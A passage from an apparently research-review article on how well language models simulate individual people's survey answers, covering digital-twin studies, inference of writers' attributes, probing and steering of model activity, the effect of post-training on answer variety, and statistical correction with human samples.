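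These figures explain why a long record can help so little. Most differences between people are specific to the question, and a personality test can reveal them only if the question relates to personality. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the person-by-question effects. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of these effects, so they are far from random.

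### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues named their paper after funhouse mirrors because the twins' errors followed patterns, of which they describe five.

The twins differed too little from one another ("insufficient individuation"). Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were 25.2% of the scale away from its own human's answers and 17.5% away from those of a model with no personal data. Adding the personal data moved the twin's answers roughly toward its human's, but not far enough.

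The researchers also found "stereotyping", because the twins were closer still, at 0.132, to twins based on demographics alone. This test is less convincing than it looks because two sets of answers from the same model share that model's errors, while people's answers contain noise that no twin can reproduce. A twin could therefore use its whole record and still end up closer to the demographic version than to the person. Park and colleagues had retest data, which allowed a fairer comparison. Their interview twins agreed with the demographic prediction about 3 percentage points more often than with the person. When Park and colleagues counted only the answers that people gave both times, the twins agreed with the person 1.5 points more often than with the prediction, so some of the apparent stereotyping came from people's own inconsistency.

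The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance ("representation bias"). This may again be partly because some groups answer less consistently than others. In Park's study, the accuracy of the best twins differed by 2.7 points between education groups, while people's agreement with their own earlier answers differed by 3.5 points. Peng and colleagues can't check this in their 19 studies, which they call a mega-study, because they have no retest.

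The "ideological biases" were more surprising than a lean to the left. The twins were more likely than their humans to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. They accepted hiring algorithms more readily, found targeted advertising less intrusive and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. They also rated ideas as less creative when told that a human had come up with them. These errors would be serious for a company testing attitudes to an AI product, because they consistently make the public look more comfortable with technology than it is.

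The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality, which in the mega-study includes excessive knowledge. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly. They also failed to show two well-known quirks of human choice, in which adding an extra product to a menu changes which of the original products people prefer. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is preselected, in a classic experiment that psychologists have written about for two decades, but not in a new experiment on the same effect. The most likely reason is that the model's training data included the classic result, so success on famous experiments is poor evidence that a twin will work on new ones.

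### New situations and changes of mind

Most tests cover what a person thinks now. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, also examined how new circumstances would change the person's mind. They had 54 people discuss healthcare, surveillance cameras or housing rules with a chatbot, which asked follow-up questions about their reasons. In a separate questionnaire, the participants said how their opinion would change if, for instance, the authorities kept camera footage for only two days and looked at it only after an incident.

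Models received the conversation and had to predict both the person's current beliefs, such as whether more reliable technology would increase their support for cameras, and their reaction to the new circumstances. A predicted reaction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale.

| | Current beliefs | Reactions to new circumstances |
|---|---|---|
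| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| People's own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

By the formula above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 54% of the distance for current beliefs and 38% for reactions. GPT-4o closed 47% and 18%. These percentages are rough because only 13 people provided usable retest answers, but reactions were clearly harder to predict than current beliefs.

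The models' main mistake was failing to predict that a person's opinion would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an opinion would change only 49% of the time. When it detected a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. Giving the models more of the conversation tended to improve their predictions of current beliefs but hardly improved their predictions of reactions.

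Li and colleagues then gave GPT-4o what a person had said about one topic, such as cameras, and asked about another, such as housing. Its accuracy in predicting current beliefs fell from 74.7% to 58.6%, about the same as the 58.5% it achieved with demographics alone. This suggests that GPT-4o was matching new questions to related remarks rather than forming a general picture of how the person thinks. A friend of that person might do better, although the study didn't test this.

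### Why the two main studies sound so different

Park's digital twins closed two-thirds of the gap to the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions twice, whereas Peng's were hardly more accurate than a model given only people's demographics. Differences in the studies' measures, models, personal data and questions could explain the contrast, and researchers have tested some of these explanations better than others.

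The choice of measure accounts for part of the contrast. The accuracy figures of 72.8% and 0.748 aren't comparable, because Park's survey score counts only exact matches and Peng's gives credit for near misses. The correlations also differ. For personality, Park and colleagues highlight a correlation calculated within each person, which measures how well a twin reproduces the relative levels of that person's traits, such as being more agreeable than anxious. Many people are more agreeable than anxious, so even demographic twins reach 0.73. Twins made from interviews reach 0.83 on this measure, but only 0.56 when the correlation is calculated across people, as in Peng's study.

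But 0.56 is still much higher than 0.20. On the General Social Survey, the twins with the full record had correlations across people of 0.64 for questions with ordered answers and 0.76 for yes-or-no questions. These figures estimate the correlation between the opinions underlying the answers. Such estimates tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, but this can hardly explain the whole difference, so the measure is not the main reason for it.

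A better model helps, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason either. With GPT-4o, Park's twins reached 68.3% accuracy with the full record and 56.2% with demographics. With Opus 5.5, accuracy rose to 72.8% and 60.4%, but the benefit of the full record stayed at about 12 points. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, along with different settings, and the highest average correlation was 0.232, with GPT-4.1. All of those models are older than Opus 5.5, so testing it on the mega-study's questions would still be worthwhile.

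In Park's results, twins with only survey answers were as accurate as those with only interviews, which is evidence against interviews being a better kind of personal data than questionnaires. Park's survey data were more closely related to the questions the twins had to answer than the data in Twin-2K-500 were. For example, when one of Park's twins had to predict someone's view of sex before marriage, its prompt included the same person's view of sex between teenagers. The records in Twin-2K-500 consist largely of personality tests, which have much less to do with hiring algorithms or luxury goods.

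The evidence is strongest that a twin's accuracy depends on how the question relates to the record the twin was built from. Ahn and colleagues compared different questions while keeping the people, the twins and the model the same. The twins recovered roughly a quarter of the lasting person-by-question effects on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. In Park's study, too, the same twins that did well on the survey had an average correlation across people of only 0.11 in the economic games, lower than the average in the mega-study. People's own choices two weeks later had a correlation of 0.44 with their first ones, so the choices were at least partly stable.

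Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 other people's answers to each new question. Even with the full personal records, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. No method is likely to predict answers to these questions much better from those records. The twins did about as well as a statistical model trained on 180 people's answers, which is respectable for a method that used none.

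The effect of the questions' novelty alone is less clear. The General Social Survey has asked its core questions for decades, and models' training text probably includes a lot about how Americans answer them. The default-effect experiments suggest that this kind of familiarity helps. But the mega-study's questions were both newer and less closely related to the personal records, so comparing the two studies can't separate these causes. To separate them, researchers would have to interview people about a subject such as hiring algorithms and then ask their digital twins new questions about it.

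## Tests of whether models can tell one writer from another

When a digital twin gets someone's opinion wrong, the model may never have learned how people like that differ from others, or it may have learned this and failed to use it in its answer. Comparing the twin's answers with the person's can't show which happened, so some researchers test whether models can tell writers apart, without asking the models to answer as anyone.

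Recognising a writer is usually easier than answering as that writer would. Most people can tell their grandmother's letters from their bank's, but few could imitate her well enough to fool the family. In the mixture formula, recognition needs only the probability that a certain kind of writer produced the text so far, while answering also needs a prediction of how that writer would continue.

### Guessing a writer's characteristics

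In *Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023), nine models read Reddit users' posts and guessed personal attributes such as location. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes overall and for 86% of locations, which it had to name without a list of options. According to *SPARC* (2026), the test used 520 real profiles that people had labelled for eight attributes.

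The 85.5% figure covers only labels that the human annotators were at least "quite certain" about, so it is weak evidence of how well models do on users whose posts reveal nothing personal. It also measures agreement with the annotators, who could be wrong. All the models did worse on the attributes that annotators found harder.

More recent results from ordinary conversations are much weaker. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, on 7,481 conversations between people and chatbots. The people had described themselves separately, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's reading of the text. The scores below can be read much like accuracy.

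| Characteristic | Kimi K2.6 | Giving everyone the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the baseline only for English proficiency and gender. One likely reason is that a single conversation contains fewer clues about the writer than a Reddit profile does. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, for example, may not reveal their religion.

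More text seems to help. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from Reddit and Debate.org. Both could identify users' politics even from discussions that weren't explicitly political, and combining guesses from several of a user's posts substantially improved accuracy. If each guess were right 60% of the time and the guesses were independent, a majority vote over 11 posts would be right 75% of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a conservative who sounds liberal in one post may well sound liberal in others.

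A model can also guess correctly by relying on a stereotype. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) deliberately chose a case where the stereotype is wrong. Three students had answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" on a biology exam. The 17-year-old wrote formally about the "numerous interpretations" of happiness, while the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the students' ages and sexes.

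Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Random guessing would give 33%. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 got between 23% and 35%, yet their average stated confidence was between 73% and 88%. DeepSeek V4 assigned the teenager's answer to an adult 90% of the time.

Lee then asked for an age without offering a list. Even Claude Fable 5 now gave an acceptable estimate for the teenager only 26% of the time, so its earlier success must have come partly from ruling out the other two students. Three texts are too few to show how often models make such mistakes, but they illustrate how a good average score could hide them. A model that assumes formal writers are adults could misjudge every formal teenager and still be right about most formal writers.

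### Matching texts by the same writer

Stereotypes are less useful for deciding whether the same person wrote two texts, because many writers share an age, sex and occupation. *AuthBench* (2026) tested 50 models on texts in many languages. When the models searched a collection for other texts by the same author, the best one had a correct text among its top five results about 26% of the time. Other models were better at judging whether two texts had the same author, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

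Results also depend on how researchers get an answer from a model. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, used the probabilities that a model gives to a text instead of asking it to judge authorship. Roughly, if an example of someone's writing makes another text easier for the model to predict, the two texts probably share a style. This worked substantially better than asking models of similar size directly, so the models had learned something about style that their ordinary answers didn't show.

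### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for such information inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, known as its internal activity. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers for each token in each layer. A linear probe is a simple formula for finding information in these numbers:

1. Give the model texts by writers whose politics the researcher knows, and record its activity for each text.
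2. Choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for conservative writers and low for liberal ones.
3. Use the same weights on new texts and check whether the sums still separate the two groups.

The weights define a direction, because changing the numbers in proportion to the weights raises the sum.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three small open models to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They trained probes to predict a score for how conservative each politician's voting record was. For politicians left out of the training, the best probe's predictions in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. After they shuffled the scores, the correlation was about 0.15.

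Most of the 0.85 correlation may come from telling the parties apart. Suppose two parties are equally large and every member of one is more conservative than every member of the other. A probe that separates the parties perfectly but ranks the members of each at random will have a rank correlation of 0.75. The probes probably picked up some differences within parties too.

The prompts also named the politicians, so the models could draw on information about them from the training data. The same probes predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. This suggests that the models place politicians and outlets on a common left-right scale, but the outlets were also well known, so the training data may have described their slant too.

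In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B single tweets by members of Congress, without their names. The model identified the author's party correctly 64.4% of the time. A probe trained on the model's activity had an AUC of 0.945, meaning it scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time.

These figures measure different things, but they can be roughly compared. The two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If each party's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly, still far above 64.4%. However, the probe, unlike the model, had been trained on labelled tweets. Tam also didn't report how well a simple word count would do after the same training.

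In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues reported that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's internal activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations came from role play designed to reveal these characteristics, so the probes' accuracy doesn't establish whether the model represents its user.

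Probes can also confuse a writing style with the person who uses it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on Llama-3.2-3B distinguished writing styles associated with women and men with an accuracy above 0.96, but were much worse at identifying the gender of the name at the end of the message. A system that relied on such a probe could easily misclassify a woman who writes in a style more common among men.

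On the real conversations in the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, probes generally did better than the baselines but were still weak. In distinguishing two equally common groups, the best scores were around 70, compared with about 50 for guessing. It therefore seems unlikely that the models contained detailed information about their users that their answers didn't reveal, although the researchers could only probe models smaller than Kimi.

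The clearest gap between a model's internal activity and its answers comes from a different task, telling human writing from AI writing. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Probes of the models' internal activity separated the human and AI texts well, as did word counts. The models' answers separated them poorly, often rating the AI texts as more human than the human ones. On average, post-training reduced the separation in the answers by a further 0.34 standard deviations.

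In Laubrock's pilot test, GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own messages as AI writing, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. But post-training doesn't always make answers worse, since it corrected several base models' poor answers when Laubrock asked whether statements containing a negation were true. The experiment shows that a model can have information that its answers don't reveal, but two people's writing may differ far less than a person's and an AI's.

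### Changing the activity and watching the answers

A probe can find information that the model never uses. For example, a probe could use the model's activity to separate British writers from American ones by their spelling, even if the spelling had no effect on the model's answers about politics. A stronger test, called steering, is to change the activity along the probe's direction and see whether the answers change too.

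Kim and colleagues steered their three models as the models wrote statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the statements' political slant, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people on a sample. Stronger steering in the conservative direction tended to produce more conservative statements, with a correlation of 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Very strong steering made the text incoherent.

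Llama 3.1 8B described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective" when Tam pushed it to the left, and wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers" when she pushed it to the right. After she removed the direction she had used to push it, the model still completed the Medicare sentence with a conservative argument, so its slant must also have other sources.

Steering experiments like these show that a direction can influence what a model writes, but not that the model uses it to tell writers apart. Researchers could test this by having a model continue texts by liberals and conservatives, with and without the direction, and checking whether removing it makes the two groups' continuations more alike.

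Researchers have found directions for character traits as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to make a "persona vector" by taking a model's average activity when it displays a trait and subtracting its average activity when it doesn't. Adding the vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers have made ten such vectors for personality, one for each end of five traits. Anthropic describes a "persona space" in several open-weight models, with one direction for how closely the model behaves like an assistant. These vectors describe characters a model can play, and they can work even if no real person has such a character.

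A single direction may be too simple to describe a viewpoint. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then examined how the models related scales such as good to bad, soft to hard, and liberal to conservative. In Llama 3.1 8B, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal prompt (correlation 0.75), while words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" under the conservative prompt (0.79). Without a prompt, the political scale and the good-to-bad scale were unrelated.

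The differences between the liberal and conservative versions were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also resembled the differences between real liberal and conservative texts from partisan news, podcasts and campaign emails (0.64). In Llama 3.1 8B, they predicted how steering along one scale, such as soft to hard, would change the model's ratings on another (0.69).

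This is strong evidence that models learn how two groups of writers connect ideas, and that what they learn affects their answers. But campaign emails are more consistently partisan than most voters. A model that treated every liberal as a writer of Democratic campaign emails could do well on this test and still exaggerate the differences between ordinary liberals and conservatives.

### From recognising a writer to answering as one

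Models do poorly at imitating a particular writer. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote one author's texts in the style of others, but the results did not get past software that checks authorship. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggle to imitate the writing of everyday authors.

Language models also struggle to reproduce opinions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer eight questions as 640 personas. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the models got the direction of the difference right only 29 to 51 times. GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the public's by an average of 31 percentage points, no better than the older GPT-4.1-mini's 30.

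Part of the gap between recognition and reproduction is unavoidable. A reader can recognise a conservative from one remark about taxes but needs to know much more to predict that person's view of the death penalty. Still, the authorship results suggest that some information in a model's activity doesn't reach its answer. Label-following may be another example, since the model relies more on the demographic profile than on the person's own answers, even though those answers are in the prompt. If so, some of the variety missing from simulated answers could be recovered without teaching the model anything new about people.

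Most of the probes described here separate large groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, so it is much less certain how much researchers can recover about individuals. To show that a model captures an individual mind, they would need a probe that predicts where people differ from their group, such as which liberals support the death penalty, and does so better than counting the words in the same people's writing.

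## Experiments with training, prompting and statistical correction

If a model has learned more about the differences between people than its answers show, changing its training, its prompts or the statistical processing of its answers should recover some of those differences. The most direct experiment compares a base model with its post-trained version. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so any variety that only the base model shows must have been lost after pretraining.

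### How training on ratings concentrates answers

When developers train a model on ratings, people usually compare pairs of answers, and a second program learns to score answers as the raters would. The developers then train the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. If this training runs to completion, the model gives each answer a probability proportional to:

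base model's probability × e^(score / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model answers A or B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. The usual scoring method gives A a score 0.41 higher than B's, the natural logarithm of 60/40. If β is 1, the trained model will answer A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. It will answer A 69% of the time if β is 0.5, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1. At these lower values, the model exaggerates the raters' majority even though the scores reflect their preferences perfectly.

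*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identified raters' preference for familiar text as another cause. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. Training on such ratings raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one, as lowering the temperature does. If β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the base model, is 0.1, the paper's estimate of the preference's strength gives a power of 6.7. A base model's split of 60 to 40 then becomes 94 to 6, even if raters consider the two answers equally good apart from familiarity. The estimate comes from ratings of an assistant's helpfulness, so the effect on opinions could be weaker or stronger.

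### Base models and their post-trained versions

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text. Models that learned from a reward wrote less varied summaries than models that learned only from examples.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested for lasting differences between simulated people. In an earlier experiment, people had picked the colour they most associated with words such as "chalk" twice, in separate rounds. One person's two choices were usually more alike than two people's choices. The researchers gave the same 199 words to ten open models, each simulating 150 people. No model came close to reproducing the lasting differences among real people, and models trained on human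 or AI preferences generally did worse than related models without that training. Most of these related models had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment mainly tests preference training rather than post-training as a whole.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested OLMo-2 at every stage of its training. They told it to pick answers at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, a task that requires no knowledge of people. They calculated what share of its answers would have to change to match the stated probabilities.

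| Stage of training | Share of answers that would have to change |
|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6% |
| After training on example answers | 32.1% |
| After training on preferences | 41.1% |
| After training with automatic checks | 44.2% |

The researchers also took the difference between the parameters of a Qwen2.5 base model and those of its post-trained version, and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The error rose from 20% with none of the difference added to 46% with all of it and 52% with 125% of it. Further training on computer code, without instructions, did not have this effect. This is strong evidence that post-training itself reduces the variety. Human ratings can't be the only reason, because a Mistral model had the same problem although its developers describe no training on human feedback.

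*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three base models and their post-trained versions could simulate public opinion, using 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. The models either answered as one person at a time or estimated directly how the population had answered. The table shows the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey, averaged over the American public and six groups, such as Republicans.

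| Model | Base, one person at a time | Post-trained, one person at a time | Base, direct estimate | Post-trained, direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Base models were much better at answering as individuals, while post-trained models were usually better at estimating the whole distribution. But the base models' simulated individuals were hardly more accurate than an even split across the answer options, which would give an error of 27.1%. Part of their advantage over post-trained models may simply be that they are less certain. On another measure, which treats near misses more leniently, they beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons. They also reproduced more accurately which groups resemble each other.

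The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The choice of model may therefore explain some of the disagreement about whether simulations exaggerate or hide group differences.

The largest comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), covers psychology experiments rather than surveys. It measures the probability each model assigned to nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Post-trained models almost always predicted people's responses less well than their base models. The average decline was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But it has grown over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the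 base models improved.

Overconfidence can't fully explain this loss, because post-training also changes which answer a model rates most likely. Binz and colleagues found that this answer matched people's answers less often after post-training, which wouldn't happen if the model had only become more certain. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People often make mistakes in reasoning experiments, and developers train models to avoid such mistakes.

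### Where base models do no better

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about post-training. It tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers, on a scale where an even split scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after post-training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9.

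The comparison favours the post-trained models in one respect, because the researchers asked them to state the whole distribution, which Grief-Albert's results suggest they do well, but read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the options. Even so, post-training helped only where people largely agreed. The gain reached 40 points on the questions with the most agreement and shrank steadily as disagreement increased. It disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. Base models did better on the most divisive questions.

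Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training raised scores by 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by reducing the spread of the models' answers. A model can therefore have a high average score on such a test but do poorly on the questions where variety matters most.

Counting different answers can also make base models look better than they are. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that ten answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into 9.3 groups on average, compared with 3.6 for the post-trained version. The groups depended on shared wording, and the questions came from a test of truthfulness, where nine different answers to one question are not obviously an advantage. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes base models as writing varied but poor answers, and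 post-trained models as writing good but similar ones.

Shypula and colleagues counted only differences between answers of acceptable quality. When they asked models for short programs and stories, models trained on preferences produced more usable variety than base models. The preference-trained models' working programs were less varied, but there were many more of them. This measure is right for someone who wants story ideas, but less suitable for simulating the public, because real respondents may give confused or badly written answers.

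Post-training seems to suppress variety more than erase it. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put selected layers of the base model back into post-trained models, which made their answers more varied while keeping them mostly correct. Replacing the same number of layers at the start or end of the model worked less well.

### What prompts can bring back

The prompting method in *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, for example "five jokes about coffee with their probabilities" instead of one joke. According to Zhang and colleagues, it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as an ordinary prompt did. In a test against a base model, it recovered about two-thirds of that model's variety. The simplest version lowered the quality of the writing, especially with smaller models, but more elaborate prompts avoided this with larger models.

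Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers, whether or not the prompt mentions probabilities. In *Verbalized Sampling*, people rated the difference between two jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 when the jokes came from separate requests, 2.93 when they came from a list and 3.01 when the list included probabilities. Probabilities made more difference for poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking only for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers per question, adding probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% and raised a small Llama model's from 92.4% to 93.8%.

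The method has also made some simulated behaviour more realistic. Zhang and colleagues used records of conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. When GPT-4.1 played the potential donor and considered several replies at each turn, its donations were closer to the real ones than with an ordinary prompt, and about as close as those of a smaller model trained on such conversations. The simulated donors still used more complicated language than real people.

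For opinion surveys, asking a model for the distribution of answers works much better than having it simulate respondents. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as 100 personas each, 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey. Asking once for the whole distribution reduced this to 22%. On the 25 questions where the direct estimates were worst, they were still off by only 34%, compared with 49% for the personas. But an estimated distribution doesn't include individual respondents, so researchers can't use it to find out whether the people who support one policy also support another.

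Researchers who need individual respondents can vary the prompt instead. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question 50 times with the same persona, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of persona-question pairs. Changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt reduced the error in the main test from 46% to 36%. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also pointed in the right direction for 76% of questions, up from 64%. Changing only spaces and punctuation had no effect. However, the method improves a simulated population more than any simulated person, because an answer that depends on the order of the options is not a lasting opinion.

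Raising the temperature helps much less than varying the prompts. In Jang's experiments, a temperature of 1.5 reduced the error by about 1.5 percentage points, while rewording and reordering the prompts reduced it by 11 points on the same questions. On some tasks, GPT-4o assigned one answer such a high probability that recovering a 70 to 30 split would have required a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's maximum was 2. Murthy and colleagues tried temperatures up to 2 with their smaller models and still found no human-like variety.

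Grief-Albert and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Moon and colleagues gave base models life stories instead of demographic labels and reported a promising match with real survey distributions. But an invented story contains no information about a real person, so it can improve a simulated sample without improving predictions about any real individual.

Even true details about a person may not help predict their responses if the details have little to do with the question. Binz and colleagues put participants' age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores into a short interview before each experiment. The effect on predictions of the participants' responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and was negligible even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. The interviews in Park's study of digital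 twins, which were closer to the survey questions, helped much more.

The paper "Artificial Hivemind" concluded that only changes in training could make models' answers more varied, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts also did this reliably.

### Training on people's answers

Whether training on human data preserves variety depends on what the training rewards. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question, and a model scores a point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. If it always says yes, it scores 0.60 points on average. If it says yes 60% of the time, it scores 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This reward teaches the model to give the majority's answer every time. The penalty used in pretraining is lowest when the model gives yes a probability of 60%, so training on people's answers with the same penalty can preserve the split.

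The best-known model trained on people's answers is Centaur, whose developers trained Llama-3.1 70B further on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments. Binz, who led its development, and colleagues later tested it on tasks that were not in its training data. They reported an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the average loss they found from ordinary post-training. Training a model further to predict people, rather than to assist them, can therefore make it more like them.

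In *SimBench*, Centaur scored 8.5, while the ordinary post-trained version of the same Llama model scored 16.6. Both did better than the base model, but for different reasons. The ordinary version did well on questions where people agree, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to represent disagreement, and no model in the study combined the two strengths.

Centaur's critics doubt that it simulates human thinking. Besides their own rewording experiment, Schröder and colleagues cite three objections by Bowers and colleagues: nobody had tested Centaur on difficult enough cases, it has none of the limits of human cognition and can therefore behave implausibly, and it is unclear how to derive a psychological theory from it. A pollster can ignore the last objection, because an accurate forecast is useful without a theory. The first two matter to anyone using Centaur on a new kind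 of question.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on a broader collection, SocSci210, which has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, their best model, with 14 billion parameters, matched the distribution of people's responses 36% better than its base model and 15% better than GPT-4o. An earlier version of the paper reported gains of 26% and 13%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

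When the model had already trained on some conditions of an experiment, its predictions for new conditions of the same experiment improved by 71%. This task is much easier because the model has seen how people respond to similar materials. Researchers could test a few versions of a message on people and use the model to predict responses to the rest. But the 71% is a relative gain, so it doesn't show how close the predictions are to people's answers.

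Other researchers train models to match a whole distribution directly. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models so that how often they give each answer matches the probabilities they state when asked. It reviews earlier work in which such training also helped with kinds of distribution the models had not been trained on. Making answers more varied is not enough, because they can become too varied, as when a model that should say yes 60% of the time says it 50% of the time. *PolyAlign* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversation by training models to match how people respond in each type of setting, instead of using one assistant style everywhere.

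*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that models' answers varied too little or too much, depending on the model and the data, and that training on examples could correct both errors. But this training requires a target for how much the answers should vary. For a question that nobody has put to people, the model may learn to reproduce its own wrong estimate.

### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

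Researchers who can question some real people don't have to trust the model's estimate. They can have the model predict everyone's answer, survey a random sample of the same population, and use the sample to measure the model's error:

corrected average = model's average for everyone + average of (human answer − model's answer) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts that 62% of a population supports a policy. For the sample, it predicts 60%, but only 55% of the people in it say they support the policy. The model overestimated support in the sample by 5 points, so the corrected estimate for the population is 62% + (55% − 60%) = 57%.

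The same sum can be written as 55% + (62% − 60%), where 55% is the survey result alone and the difference in brackets is the model's contribution. The model predicts 60% support in the sample and 62% in the whole population, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many opponents, so the estimate moves up by 2 points. If the sample is random, the method's estimates are correct on average, however biased the model is.

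A poor model can still make the estimate less precise. In a survey of 500 people with 55% support, the standard error is about 2.2 points. If the model's yes-or-no answers are unrelated to people's real ones, the formula adds their noise to the survey's, and the standard error rises to about 3.1 points. Statisticians therefore usually multiply the model's contribution by a weight, which they set close to zero if the model's answers don't help predict people's.

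With the best weight and a very large number of predictions, the survey becomes as precise as one with 1 / (1 − r²) times as many respondents, where r is the correlation across people between predictions and answers. A correlation of 0.20, about the average for the digital twins in Peng's 19 studies, is equivalent to adding only 4% more respondents, compared with 56% for a correlation of 0.60. A model that can predict how people differ is therefore useful even to a researcher who only wants an average.

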